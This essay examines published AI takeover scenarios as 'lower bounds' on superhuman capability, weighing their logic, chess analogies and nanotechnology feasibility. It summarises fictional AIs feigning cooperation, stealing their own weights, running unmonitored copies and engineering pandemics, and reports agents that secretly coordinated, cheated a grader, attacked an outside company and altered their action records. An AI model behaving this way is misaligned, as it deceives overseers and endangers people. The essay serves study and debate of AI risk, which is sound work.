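# Concrete AI takeover scenarios as lower bounds on superhuman capability

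## What these scenarios are and why people offer them

A concrete AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how one or more AIs could gain control that humans cannot reverse, with or without killing people. The AI is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The accounts range in length from a paragraph to several chapters of a book.

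People offer most of these scenarios in reply to someone who asks how an AI could defeat humanity. The question is a response to the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI, whether hostile or indifferent to us, would have some way to do it. Some who ask are sceptics, who suspect that if nobody can name a way, there may not be one. Others accept the danger and want to know what to defend against.

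One common reply is to decline to say how an AI would take over, and to compare the question to chess. Everyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can say which moves he will use, and the amateur gains nothing by demanding them in advance. Listeners who doubt that intelligence converts so readily into physical power tend to find this answer empty, so the person making the argument often describes a specific route to takeover, such as self-replicating nanomachines or an engineered plague. When the listener finds a weak step in it, the speaker answers that the route was only an illustration of the general claim and that a superintelligence would think of something better. The listener then asks what that would be, and the exchange repeats.

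The phrase "lower bound" goes with that last answer. In mathematics, a lower bound is a number that the true value equals or exceeds. Someone who calls a takeover route a lower bound means that a superintelligence could do at least this much, so if the estimate is wrong, the real danger should be greater.

### The passage in *AGI Ruin*

The best-known use of the phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022, gives a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Point 2 opens with the general claim that a system with high enough cognitive powers and a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" (an internet connection would be enough) will have little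 trouble working its way up to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

Only then does he turn to an example. He usually picks nanotechnology, he writes, because detailed analysis already exists of "physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do, and those bounds "are sufficient to carry the point". His "lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone then runs as follows:

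1. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that turn such sequences into proteins and ship them to the customer.
2. It bribes or persuades a human, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins assemble into a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the real nanomachinery.
4. That machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. They copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
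5. The machines spread around the world, perhaps on the jet stream, hide in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

Losing to such an intelligence, he concludes, looks "at least as deadly as" everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

"Lower bound" has two meanings in this passage. The first is that nanotechnology could perform at least as well as the existing analysis indicates, which an engineer could check. The second is that a superintelligence could do at least as well in a fight with humanity as the plan of attack described. This is a claim about what minds smarter than Yudkowsky's would find.

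In an aside, he recalls that when he first told the story, critics asked how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that made such predictions accurate for a great many proteins. MIRI later published an edited version that keeps the aside and the five steps, and puts the abstract claim in a separate paragraph from the nanotechnology.

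### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky had been telling this story for well over a decade. Much of the later passage already appears in his chapter on artificial intelligence in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the chapter, the AI solves the protein folding problem, orders proteins from online laboratories, and finds a human to mix them, through payment or deception. The proteins form a very primitive nanosystem, which might take instructions as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That system builds a better one, and the process repeats until it reaches molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing by machines that place atoms or small molecules at chosen positions, including machines that copy themselves.

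The 2008 version was about speed. Yudkowsky imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one and asked how soon it could acquire physical tools to match. He guessed about a week from the moment it could solve protein folding. The scenario ends when the mind has the technology, and nobody dies in it. Yudkowsky did not call the plan a lower bound, but he expressed the same idea. He wrote that the mind would have some 19,500 subjective years to think during that week, and that with that much time perhaps he too would find a better way. He offered a few guesses at what the better way might be, but concluded, "I don't know. I'm not that smart."

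Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the scenario to a much larger readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He retold Yudkowsky's mail-order DNA story and gave a more general outline in four phases: an AI under development becomes good at improving AI, improves itself, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts in the open. For the last phase, he suggested that tiny factories planted everywhere beforehand could release nerve gas or insect-sized robots at a set time. He added that a superintelligence could probably devise a more effective way of killing.

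By the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky's own version had more stages. Proteins from the laboratories form an artificial equivalent of a ribosome (the part of a living cell that assembles proteins), which makes second-stage nanotechnology, which makes a third stage, which makes diamondoid machines. He stopped there, saying that what came next would hardly matter to us. The 2022 passage describes what came next, and is much more specific about how people die, though it includes less chemistry than the earlier versions.

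### Four longer scenarios

Other writers have answered the same question at greater length, and not all of them with nanotechnology.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, also began as a reply in a discussion thread, according to the copy on LessWrong. A company's automated training run produces an AI that has read about "Clippy", a fictional machine bent on making paperclips, and comes to suspect that it is Clippy. It breaks out through a badly coded website, steals cryptocurrency to rent computing power, and then uses a flaw in Linux to take over about a billion devices. It sets people against one another on social media, destroys a rival government system and trains a far more capable successor. The successor turns humans into "gray goo" with an ecosystem of nanomachines that run tiny neural networks. Gwern rules out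 the more familiar kind of goo, a single machine that can take any molecule apart, as infeasible. A passage on how easily people blunder with nuclear weapons implies that missiles also play a part. Gwern says the story is meant to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence, using only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about in 2022.

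*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, follows a model called U3. Within months, U3 develops a molecular machine that converts biological molecules into their mirror images, and then tools for assembling these into a cell membrane. Most of humanity dies from conventional war and from mirror-life mold, an organism built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Clymer says at the outset that the story describes what could go wrong and is not a prediction.

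Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) aimed instead for "predictive accuracy" in *AI 2027*. They describe the scenario as their best guess, though only one of many possible futures, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its AI is working against it. The next month, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the AI, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins officials' trust, manages a huge build-up of robots and factories, and strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the merged system releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a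 chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers return to a design they can monitor and build a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. Humanity survives, and a small committee of company leaders and officials holds enormous power.

*AI 2027* concedes that guessing the strategy of such an AI is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It gives a detailed scenario anyway because, the team write, "much of the value of our project would be lost" if they merely asserted that the AI's intelligence would find a way to win. Working out the details forced them to notice questions they would otherwise have skipped, and it gives others predictions to score later. The team deliberately keep one part of the scenario modest, much as Yudkowsky does. Their AI gets its way in Washington through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and they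 say the plot would still work if it were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. They chose this partly because grander claims about persuasion put readers off. Rodriguez and Cox describe the group's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as what the team think should happen instead: a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Three chapters tell the story of an AI named Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review, summarises how Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, identifies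 the disease as a laboratory-engineered cancer. Sable then improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space.

In the page-by-page excerpts in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, the story opens with Sable working on mathematics problems for sixteen hours across 200,000 processors. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, but refrains because a proof would attract attention. Later it builds a narrow, obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their case rests on the arguments in the first part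 of the book. They treat the details of Sable's path as one arbitrary choice among many.

| Scenario | How humanity loses | What the author says it is for |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin*, point 2 | Mail-order proteins lead to self-replicating nanomachines, which kill everyone at once | A "lower-bound model" of what a powerful intelligence could do |
| Gwern's Clippy story | Hacking and mass manipulation, then nanomachines and missiles | Imagining a fast takeoff from known methods |
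| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Mirror-life mold and conventional war | Showing what could go wrong, without predicting it |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Political influence and a robot economy, then bioweapons and drones | Predictive accuracy, and starting a debate |
| The Sable story | An engineered pandemic, then microscopic factories | Making the danger concrete, without predicting it |

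### Conjunction, disjunction and conditional probability

Disputes about these stories often depend on how the probability of a whole story relates to the probability of its parts. The rules are simple, and a trip to work can illustrate them.

Suppose Maria has to be in the city by nine. She usually takes a bus to the station and then a train. She has a 90% chance of catching the bus and, if she catches it, an 80% chance of catching the train. That 80% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that the whole plan works is the product of the two, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%.

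"Maria catches the bus and the train" is a conjunction, a claim that several things are all true. A conjunction is never more probable than any one of its parts, because every morning Maria catches both, she also catches the bus. The probability can fall quickly as parts are added. If the journey had ten legs, each with a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones went well, she would complete it only about 35% of the time.

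Now suppose that a neighbour also drives to the city and has a seat free on half of all mornings. "Maria gets there by public transport or by car" is a disjunction, a claim that at least one of several things is true. A disjunction is never less probable than any one of its parts, so her chance of getting there is at least 72%. The exact figure depends on another conditional probability, how often the car is available on mornings when public transport fails. If the car's availability is unrelated to public transport, that is still 50%, and her overall chance is 0.72 + (0.28 × 0.5) = 0.86. But snow might stop both the bus and the car. If the car is available on only a quarter of the mornings when public transport fails, her chance is 0.72 + (0.28 × 0.25) = 0.79.

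A specific route to takeover works only if every step in it works. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, a laboratory has to ship the proteins, a human has to mix them, the mixture has to become a working nanofactory, and everything after that has to work too. Each added step can only lower the probability of the whole scenario, even when it makes the story easier to believe. Judging the more detailed story to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. The general claim that a superhuman AI could take over is true if any route would work, including routes that nobody has described. Just after its nanotechnology passage, *AGI Ruin* names a couple of other routes, such as an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers, or one that can handle humans as "manipulable machinery".

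Someone can therefore consistently think the emailed-DNA story very unlikely and the general claim very likely. But if one obstacle would block most of the routes, the way snow stops both the bus and the car, they can also consistently think both unlikely, however many routes people list.

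## How an argument from a lower bound works

People who call a takeover route a lower bound seldom write out the argument behind the phrase. In full, it has four premises:

1. Some feat, such as building self-replicating nanomachines, is physically possible.
2. A particular AI could achieve that feat with the time, equipment and secrecy available to it.
3. The feat would be enough for a takeover.
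4. A smarter AI can do at least as much as a less smart one.

If all four hold, that AI could take over, and so could any smarter one.

Published design calculations support the physical possibility of the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's story. The claim that an AI could build it rests on everyday facts: companies sell made-to-order proteins, strangers will do odd jobs for money, and AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded shapes of many proteins. Building it would be enough for a takeover because machines that kill everyone within the same second leave nobody to fight back, and because an AI that commands tiny factories no longer needs human workers. The last premise looks true almost by definition, if "smarter" means better at getting what one wants.

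The argument weakens in a different way depending on which premise is false. If the feat violates physical law, no AI can perform it, and the example doesn't support the argument. If the feat is possible but takes thirty years of laboratory work, we learn little from it about an AI that has to finish before anyone notices. If an AI could perform the feat but people could still recover, the argument gives a lower bound on the harm an AI could do, which may be terrible, but doesn't show that an AI could take over. And if being smarter doesn't always mean being able to do more, the conclusion applies only to the AI that someone has analysed.

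Premise 2 is easier to defend when it is about an AI of modest ability. Yudkowsky's version is about a "sufficiently powerful intelligence". A reader who doubts that any mind could get from an internet connection to a nanofactory has no reason to grant that premise, and hearing that a smarter mind could do even more won't help. *AI 2027* describes a more modest AI, one that is as good at office politics as a lobbyist. Readers have some idea of what lobbyists can do, and premise 4 then extends the result to AIs whose abilities nobody can judge.

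### Lower bounds in mathematics

Mathematicians often prove a lower bound by producing an example. Suppose you want to place four dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one centimetre apart. The corners of a square with one-centimetre sides give four such pairs. A diamond with the same side length and a shorter diagonal of one centimetre gives five. This proves that the maximum is at least five, even if you don't know the best arrangement and haven't looked at any others.

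Now suppose someone measures carelessly and offers the square as proof that the maximum is at least five. The square's diagonals are about 1.41 centimetres long, so it has only four pairs and proves nothing of the kind. The claim is true all the same, because of the diamond. A failed example doesn't refute a lower bound. It just fails to establish it, and the claim has to rely on whatever other support it has. (Outside mathematics, a failure can also be evidence about the claim, depending on how people came to choose the example.)

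"It was only a lower bound" is a poor reply to someone who has found a flaw in a takeover route, because a flawed route doesn't establish a lower bound. People who give this reply usually mean that they believe the general claim on other grounds, and they should explain those grounds instead.

The takeover argument also uses its example twice. Let *F* be the feat, *C* what the AI can do and *R* the least that a takeover requires. Capabilities don't really lie on a single scale, but treating them as if they did does no harm here. Premises 1 and 2 amount to *C* ≥ *F*, meaning that the AI can do at least as much as the feat requires. Premise 3 amounts to *F* ≥ *R*, meaning that a takeover requires no more than the feat does. Together, the premises imply *C* ≥ *R*, so the AI can do enough to take over.

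Choosing an example therefore involves a trade-off. Self-replicating nanomachines would clearly be enough for an AI to win, but it is hard to show that an AI could build them, whereas an AI could clearly break into computers, which is hard to prove sufficient.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The comparison with Magnus Carlsen, by contrast, starts from general superiority and concludes that the superior player will win somehow, so it needs no example. Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), with Garry Kasparov as the champion. He writes that he can't predict Kasparov's moves any better than those of an ordinary grandmaster, but that believing Kasparov is the better player means predicting that the final position will be a win for Kasparov. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn,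 but he can predict that they will arrive.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, contrasts this in *What is Vingean uncertainty?* with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You can't predict those moves either, but you have no reason to expect to lose. The confidence therefore comes from knowing something about how the player chooses, not from the unpredictability itself.

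Yudkowsky and Soares apply this argument to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book, replacing the champion with the chess program Stockfish 17. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever goal it is steering towards.

Showing that particular takeover routes would fail doesn't refute this argument, because it doesn't rely on any specific route. But it does depend on other knowledge. In the airport example, Yudkowsky lists what he has to know about his friend: that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city. He also takes for granted that there is a road to the airport and that the car works. Kasparov has a track record of beating ordinary masters, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, but no AI has a record of defeating humanity.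 People who expect an AI to win are extrapolating from its performance at other things and assuming that a good enough player can win from the AI's starting position.

### Chess with missing pieces

A normal chess game starts with equal forces, but a sceptic would deny that an AI that has just escaped a company's control is evenly matched with its opponents. Chess players can study unequal forces by playing "at odds", where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing.

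In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used odds games to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal is an amateur, rated about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, where a master has about 2,200. The chess engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549. Based on these ratings, titotal had about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. But when Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won around twenty in a row before titotal drew, and titotal took about thirty more games to win one.

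titotal's method against the queenless Stockfish was to avoid disasters and swap pieces at every chance. By the usual points system, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have traded off all their knights and bishops, the score is 27 to 18, and the lead is 50%. There are also fewer pieces left with which Stockfish can set traps. titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence, some shortage of resources is too great to overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. Its author would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters together, but expects it to lose without its queen.

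Later results make the queen look like a much smaller handicap. Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, which is a poor way to play from a position that such an opponent would always win. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to start with fewer pieces and play against fallible humans. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now has to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against a Leela with no queen. titotal is far below that level. The comparison isn't exact, since blitz gives a player only a few minutes for the whole game. But in Jerusalem the humans had ninety minutes each, plus thirty seconds a move, and Leela, playing without a rook, still won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents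 with an average rating of 2,166. The organisers checked the games with Stockfish and found that in every game Leela lost, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%.

A few months later, Leela's operators offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over thirty blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize by 20 points to 14. The operators also found that Leela did worse when people had more time.

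titotal's general point survives, since no program will win with only a king. But it would have been a mistake to take the Stockfish games as a limit on what a program could do without its queen. They were only a lower bound, and a low one, because nobody had yet built a program for the purpose.

None of this establishes how large an AI's handicap would be in a real conflict. titotal notes that secrets, betrayals, new technology and a far wider choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent party. But an AI that people catch early may face all the world's armed forces while it still depends on humans for electricity and servers. Readers replied that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure to win. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the AI can build up its strength in secret, which is part of premise 2. Both the chess argument and the lower-bound argument need an account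 of what an AI could do from a weak start.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman object to the comparison for other reasons. Humans would have AI tools too in a real conflict, so the contest would be between an AI with long-term plans and people assisted by AIs that do short, checkable tasks. They also argue that the world, unlike a chess game, is chaotic, and nobody can predict much past a certain horizon. They therefore expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-range strategy.

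As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 and earned a third as much, so the people who run large organisations aren't the ones with the highest scores. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences among Swedish men are tiny compared with the gap between humans and such a system. The point about chaos is better, but it counts mainly against plans that depend on predicting what millions of people will do. Yudkowsky's route depends mostly on engineering, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at engineering and hacking. Their case against that route therefore has to rest on the defenders having AI tools that are about as good and that stay on the human side.

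### Drexler's bounds on what physics allows

Most of the detailed analysis behind the nanotechnology example comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, especially his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to the conceptual design stage of an ordinary engineering project, except that its purpose is to find out what later tools could make. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the consequences of what people happen to do.

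The engineer chooses a device that nobody can yet make and designs it from parts whose behaviour known physics can predict. Wherever the calculations are uncertain, the design leaves a wide margin. If the engineer calculates that a rod could withstand ten times the force it has to, the calculation could be off by a factor of five and the rod would still hold. For the same reason, the engineer prefers a clumsy mechanism that is easy to analyse to an elegant one that isn't. If the analysis is right, people could eventually build something at least as good as the resulting design, though the design is a poor prediction of what they will build.

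Some of these modest designs would be remarkably capable machines. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, goes through the capabilities listed at the start of Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which include assembling a kilogram of objects, molecule by molecule, in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) and a production system that could double its own capital stock in the same time. Drexler describes all of them as apparently physically possible and practically realizable, though he distinguishes what such machines "would be" from what they "will be". Rintamaki thinks the mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests, but he counts only a handful of relevant experiments.

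The lack of experiments matters because a safety margin can cover a wrong estimate of a known effect, such as how much heat will make a part wobble, but can't be relied on to cover an effect that nobody thought to include. Generous margins on every part also don't guarantee that the parts will work together. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Rintamaki says that it is still not well understood.

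Even a sound design of this kind supports only premise 1, because it describes a finished machine but not how to develop it or how long that will take. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, compares the work to climbing a mountain by way of a series of base camps, and warns against confusing "mere glimpses of the summit" with being near it. Many technologies were possible in principle long before anyone built them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) put the products of molecular manufacturing a few decades away, and noted that engineers had electrical relays in the 1820s but built computers from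 them only much later.

Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence could make the same progress far faster than people did. It might, if most of the delay came from thinking. A faster mind doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a courier, though it might need fewer experiments. How many fewer is one of the main disagreements between the two sides, and *Nanosystems* can't settle it.

### "Burn all GPUs"

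*AGI Ruin* contains another extreme feat of nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky presents as an overestimate, though readers can easily mistake it for another lower bound. In point 6, he argues that whoever first builds a safe AGI will have to use it for some very large task that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which would require nanomachines to find and destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which companies train most of their AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this, and he calls it a "mild overestimate" of how much power the real task would take.

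The nanotechnology example in point 2 is meant to set a lower bound on what an AI can do, whereas burning all GPUs is meant to set an upper bound on what stopping the other developers requires. Burning all GPUs would stop them, so the least demanding task that would stop them can't be more demanding than that. Yudkowsky remarks that if burning all GPUs weren't an overestimate, it would itself be the least demanding task, and he couldn't then deny recommending it.

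An example can establish the "overestimate" part if it really would stop the other developers, but it can't establish the "mild" part. That part requires that no much easier task would also work, which an example of a hard task can't show. Similarly, a house that sold for a million dollars proves that you can get a house for a million, but not that you can't get one for a hundred thousand. Yudkowsky therefore argues separately, in point 7, that nobody has managed to name a task that is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, that there is no reason why one should exist, and that stopping every other developer takes a lot of power. This argument relies on a failed search and a general expectation, and its strength depends on how hard people have looked.

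The difference matters because Yudkowsky uses the example to set a standard for safety proposals. He asks whether each one would work on an AI powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. If a much weaker system could do what is needed, a proposal could fail that test and still be good enough.

### What could a billion experts build?

Epoch AI has proposed a way to support premise 2 better. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It suggests that a few researchers choose one technology and define it concretely, state some assumptions about the AIs (their number, their speed, and the robots or other equipment they control), and then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop it or what resources they would need. This extends Drexler's method to include the AIs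 that would build the technology.

Damon Binder's study of energy is the only public example of this that Epoch AI can think of. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Epoch AI also defends exploratory engineering by citing past successes such as Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's communications satellites, but admits that it picked these cases to make its point and that the failures might look much worse.

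Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by considering less capable AIs instead. It imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If a researcher could show that these AIs would need only a few years to develop molecular nanotechnology, then a billion much smarter AIs could "surely" do the same. If the researcher found that they probably couldn't, smarter AIs still might, because the first group's abilities are only a lower bound on what smarter AIs could do. But people would at least know which further abilities to argue about.

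The word "surely" stands for premise 4. A decent argument for this premise is that a smarter AI could always follow the less smart one's plan, and would depart from it only to do better. The argument works when both AIs start from the same position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that it can fail for particular skills. The post describes a position in which White has extra pieces but can't make use of them, so the game is an obvious draw to a human player. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. It would still beat any human in a normal game, and the author concludes that an AI could likewise have strange gaps and still win a fight for control of the future. That seems right about the fight as a whole, but a lower bound on one particular feat, such as assembling a nanofactory, requires the smarter AI to be at least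 as good at that feat.

A more serious problem is that an AI plotting against its owners might start from a worse position than Epoch AI's billion experts. The experts could work in the open, with laboratories and the cooperation of their owners. The AI might be far smarter but have fewer copies, no laboratory of its own, and people checking what it does. Being smarter makes up for some of that, but we can no longer say that the AI could "surely" do what the experts could. A positive answer to Epoch AI's question would show that AIs could develop the technology if people helped them. Showing that an AI could take over secretly would require further argument, though less would be required for a takeover in which people willingly hand over the laboratories.

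### Bounds set by observation

The simplest way to show that an AI can do something is to watch one do it. Two results from 2026 have substantially raised the known lower bound on what AI can do.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 that as you add dots to a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs at distance one grows only slightly faster than the number of dots. To disprove this, the model had to show that some arrangements have more of these pairs than he proposed, which puts a lower bound on the largest possible number.

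The proof shows that an AI can find something that human specialists had missed for eighty years. This counts against the argument that if there were a way to defeat humanity, some human would have thought of it. But a mathematical problem has an exact statement and no opponent, solving it needs no equipment, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. We can also infer little about the model's reliability from a single success, and an AI attempting a takeover might need dozens of steps to go right, some of them on the first try.

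The other result, which is closer to the subject, comes from July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and published its findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week and divided up work on large projects to cheat the test. Some risked their own results by taking part in experiments for the group's benefit. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had an incomplete record and relied heavily on AI agents to read it, so some details may be wrong.

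Here, AIs organised in large numbers without permission and attacked an outside company, so those parts of a takeover story are hard to dismiss as fantasy. The agents' goal, however, was a passing grade. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that the automated grader would also check how they had got them, and METR found that most of the attack was an attempt to learn more about the grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. The agents tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the grader, not human investigators, and did so only on a small scale in the records METR examined. They did all of this on computers that OpenAI ran and paid for, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended.

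## Molecular nanotechnology, link by link

Yudkowsky's story of the emailed DNA depends on a chain of five technologies. First, an AI has to design proteins that do what it wants. Second, the proteins have to assemble themselves into a machine. Third, that machine has to build things in a material stiffer than protein. Fourth, those things have to copy themselves. Fifth, the copies have to spread around the world and get into people's blood. The evidence for the first link is very good, but there is hardly any for the third, which leads from protein machinery to "diamondoid bacteria".

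### Designing the proteins

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict proteins' shapes from structures that laboratories had already measured, and real proteins turned out to be regular enough for this to work. Critics who thought such prediction would be too hard even for a superintelligence had a respectable reason. In the usual mathematical models of folding, the hardest cases, which AlphaFold 2 didn't solve, become infeasible to compute as the chain of amino acids gets longer.

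That should make us wary of any argument that a problem is too hard to compute, since someone may find a shortcut that covers the cases people care about. But this shortcut depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of well over a hundred thousand measured structures that laboratories took about fifty years to build.

Yudkowsky's AI has to work in the other direction, starting with a job and looking for a chain that will fold into a shape that does it. Specialised programs have done this for some years. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can do much of this using reasoning and ordinary computer code. It also reported that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding to five targets.

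The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the results of two protein design experiments in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to stick to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. In the second experiment, the models rewrote parts of proteins that already worked, which is easier. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies, 179 still bound the target.

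Binding is about the simplest thing a designed protein can do. A nanofactory needs parts that also move, operate in sequence and pass things along. Even for binding, an 11% success rate is much more useful to a laboratory than to a person with a beaker. Suppose a device needs five new parts, each of which has to bind its neighbour, and each design works with a probability of 0.109, independently of the others. With one design for each part, all five work about once in 65,000 attempts. With twenty designs for each part, any given part has a 90% chance of at least one working design, and there is a 59% chance that all five parts do.

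Someone then has to test all hundred proteins to find out which ones those are. Yudkowsky's story has no testing stage, because the human who mixes the proteins doesn't know what they are for. An AI could pay a company to run the tests, or it could become so good at design that it hardly needs them. Neither is far-fetched, but the first would take more time and involve more people than the story describes, and the second goes well beyond current results.

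### From proteins to something stiffer

Protein machines in living cells build things other than protein. Ribosomes make only proteins, which then make the rest of the cell. Some of these proteins build hard materials, such as bone and shell in animals and the glass walls of diatoms, which are single-celled algae. So if "stiffer than protein" only means stiff, organisms already demonstrate the third link in water at room temperature.

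Chemists have also made many small machines of their own, and *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) collects examples. With DNA origami, researchers can make strands of DNA fold themselves into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule on one side, swings it across and releases it on the other, driven by changes in the acidity of the liquid. Other chemists have built "nanocars" with football-shaped carbon molecules for wheels. Their top speed is about 300 nanometres an hour, so crossing a finger would take eight years.

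None of these machines makes diamond, and a machine that works in water may be a poor starting point. The reactions proposed for building with diamond use fragments so reactive that they would bond to almost anything nearby, so the designs require a vacuum, but proteins normally need water to keep their shape. titotal, a computational physicist, also doubts that a protein machine would help with the chemistry. The machine would have to stop the tools from sticking to each other, and it isn't obvious why a wobbly protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled instrument.

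### Picking up two carbon atoms and letting go

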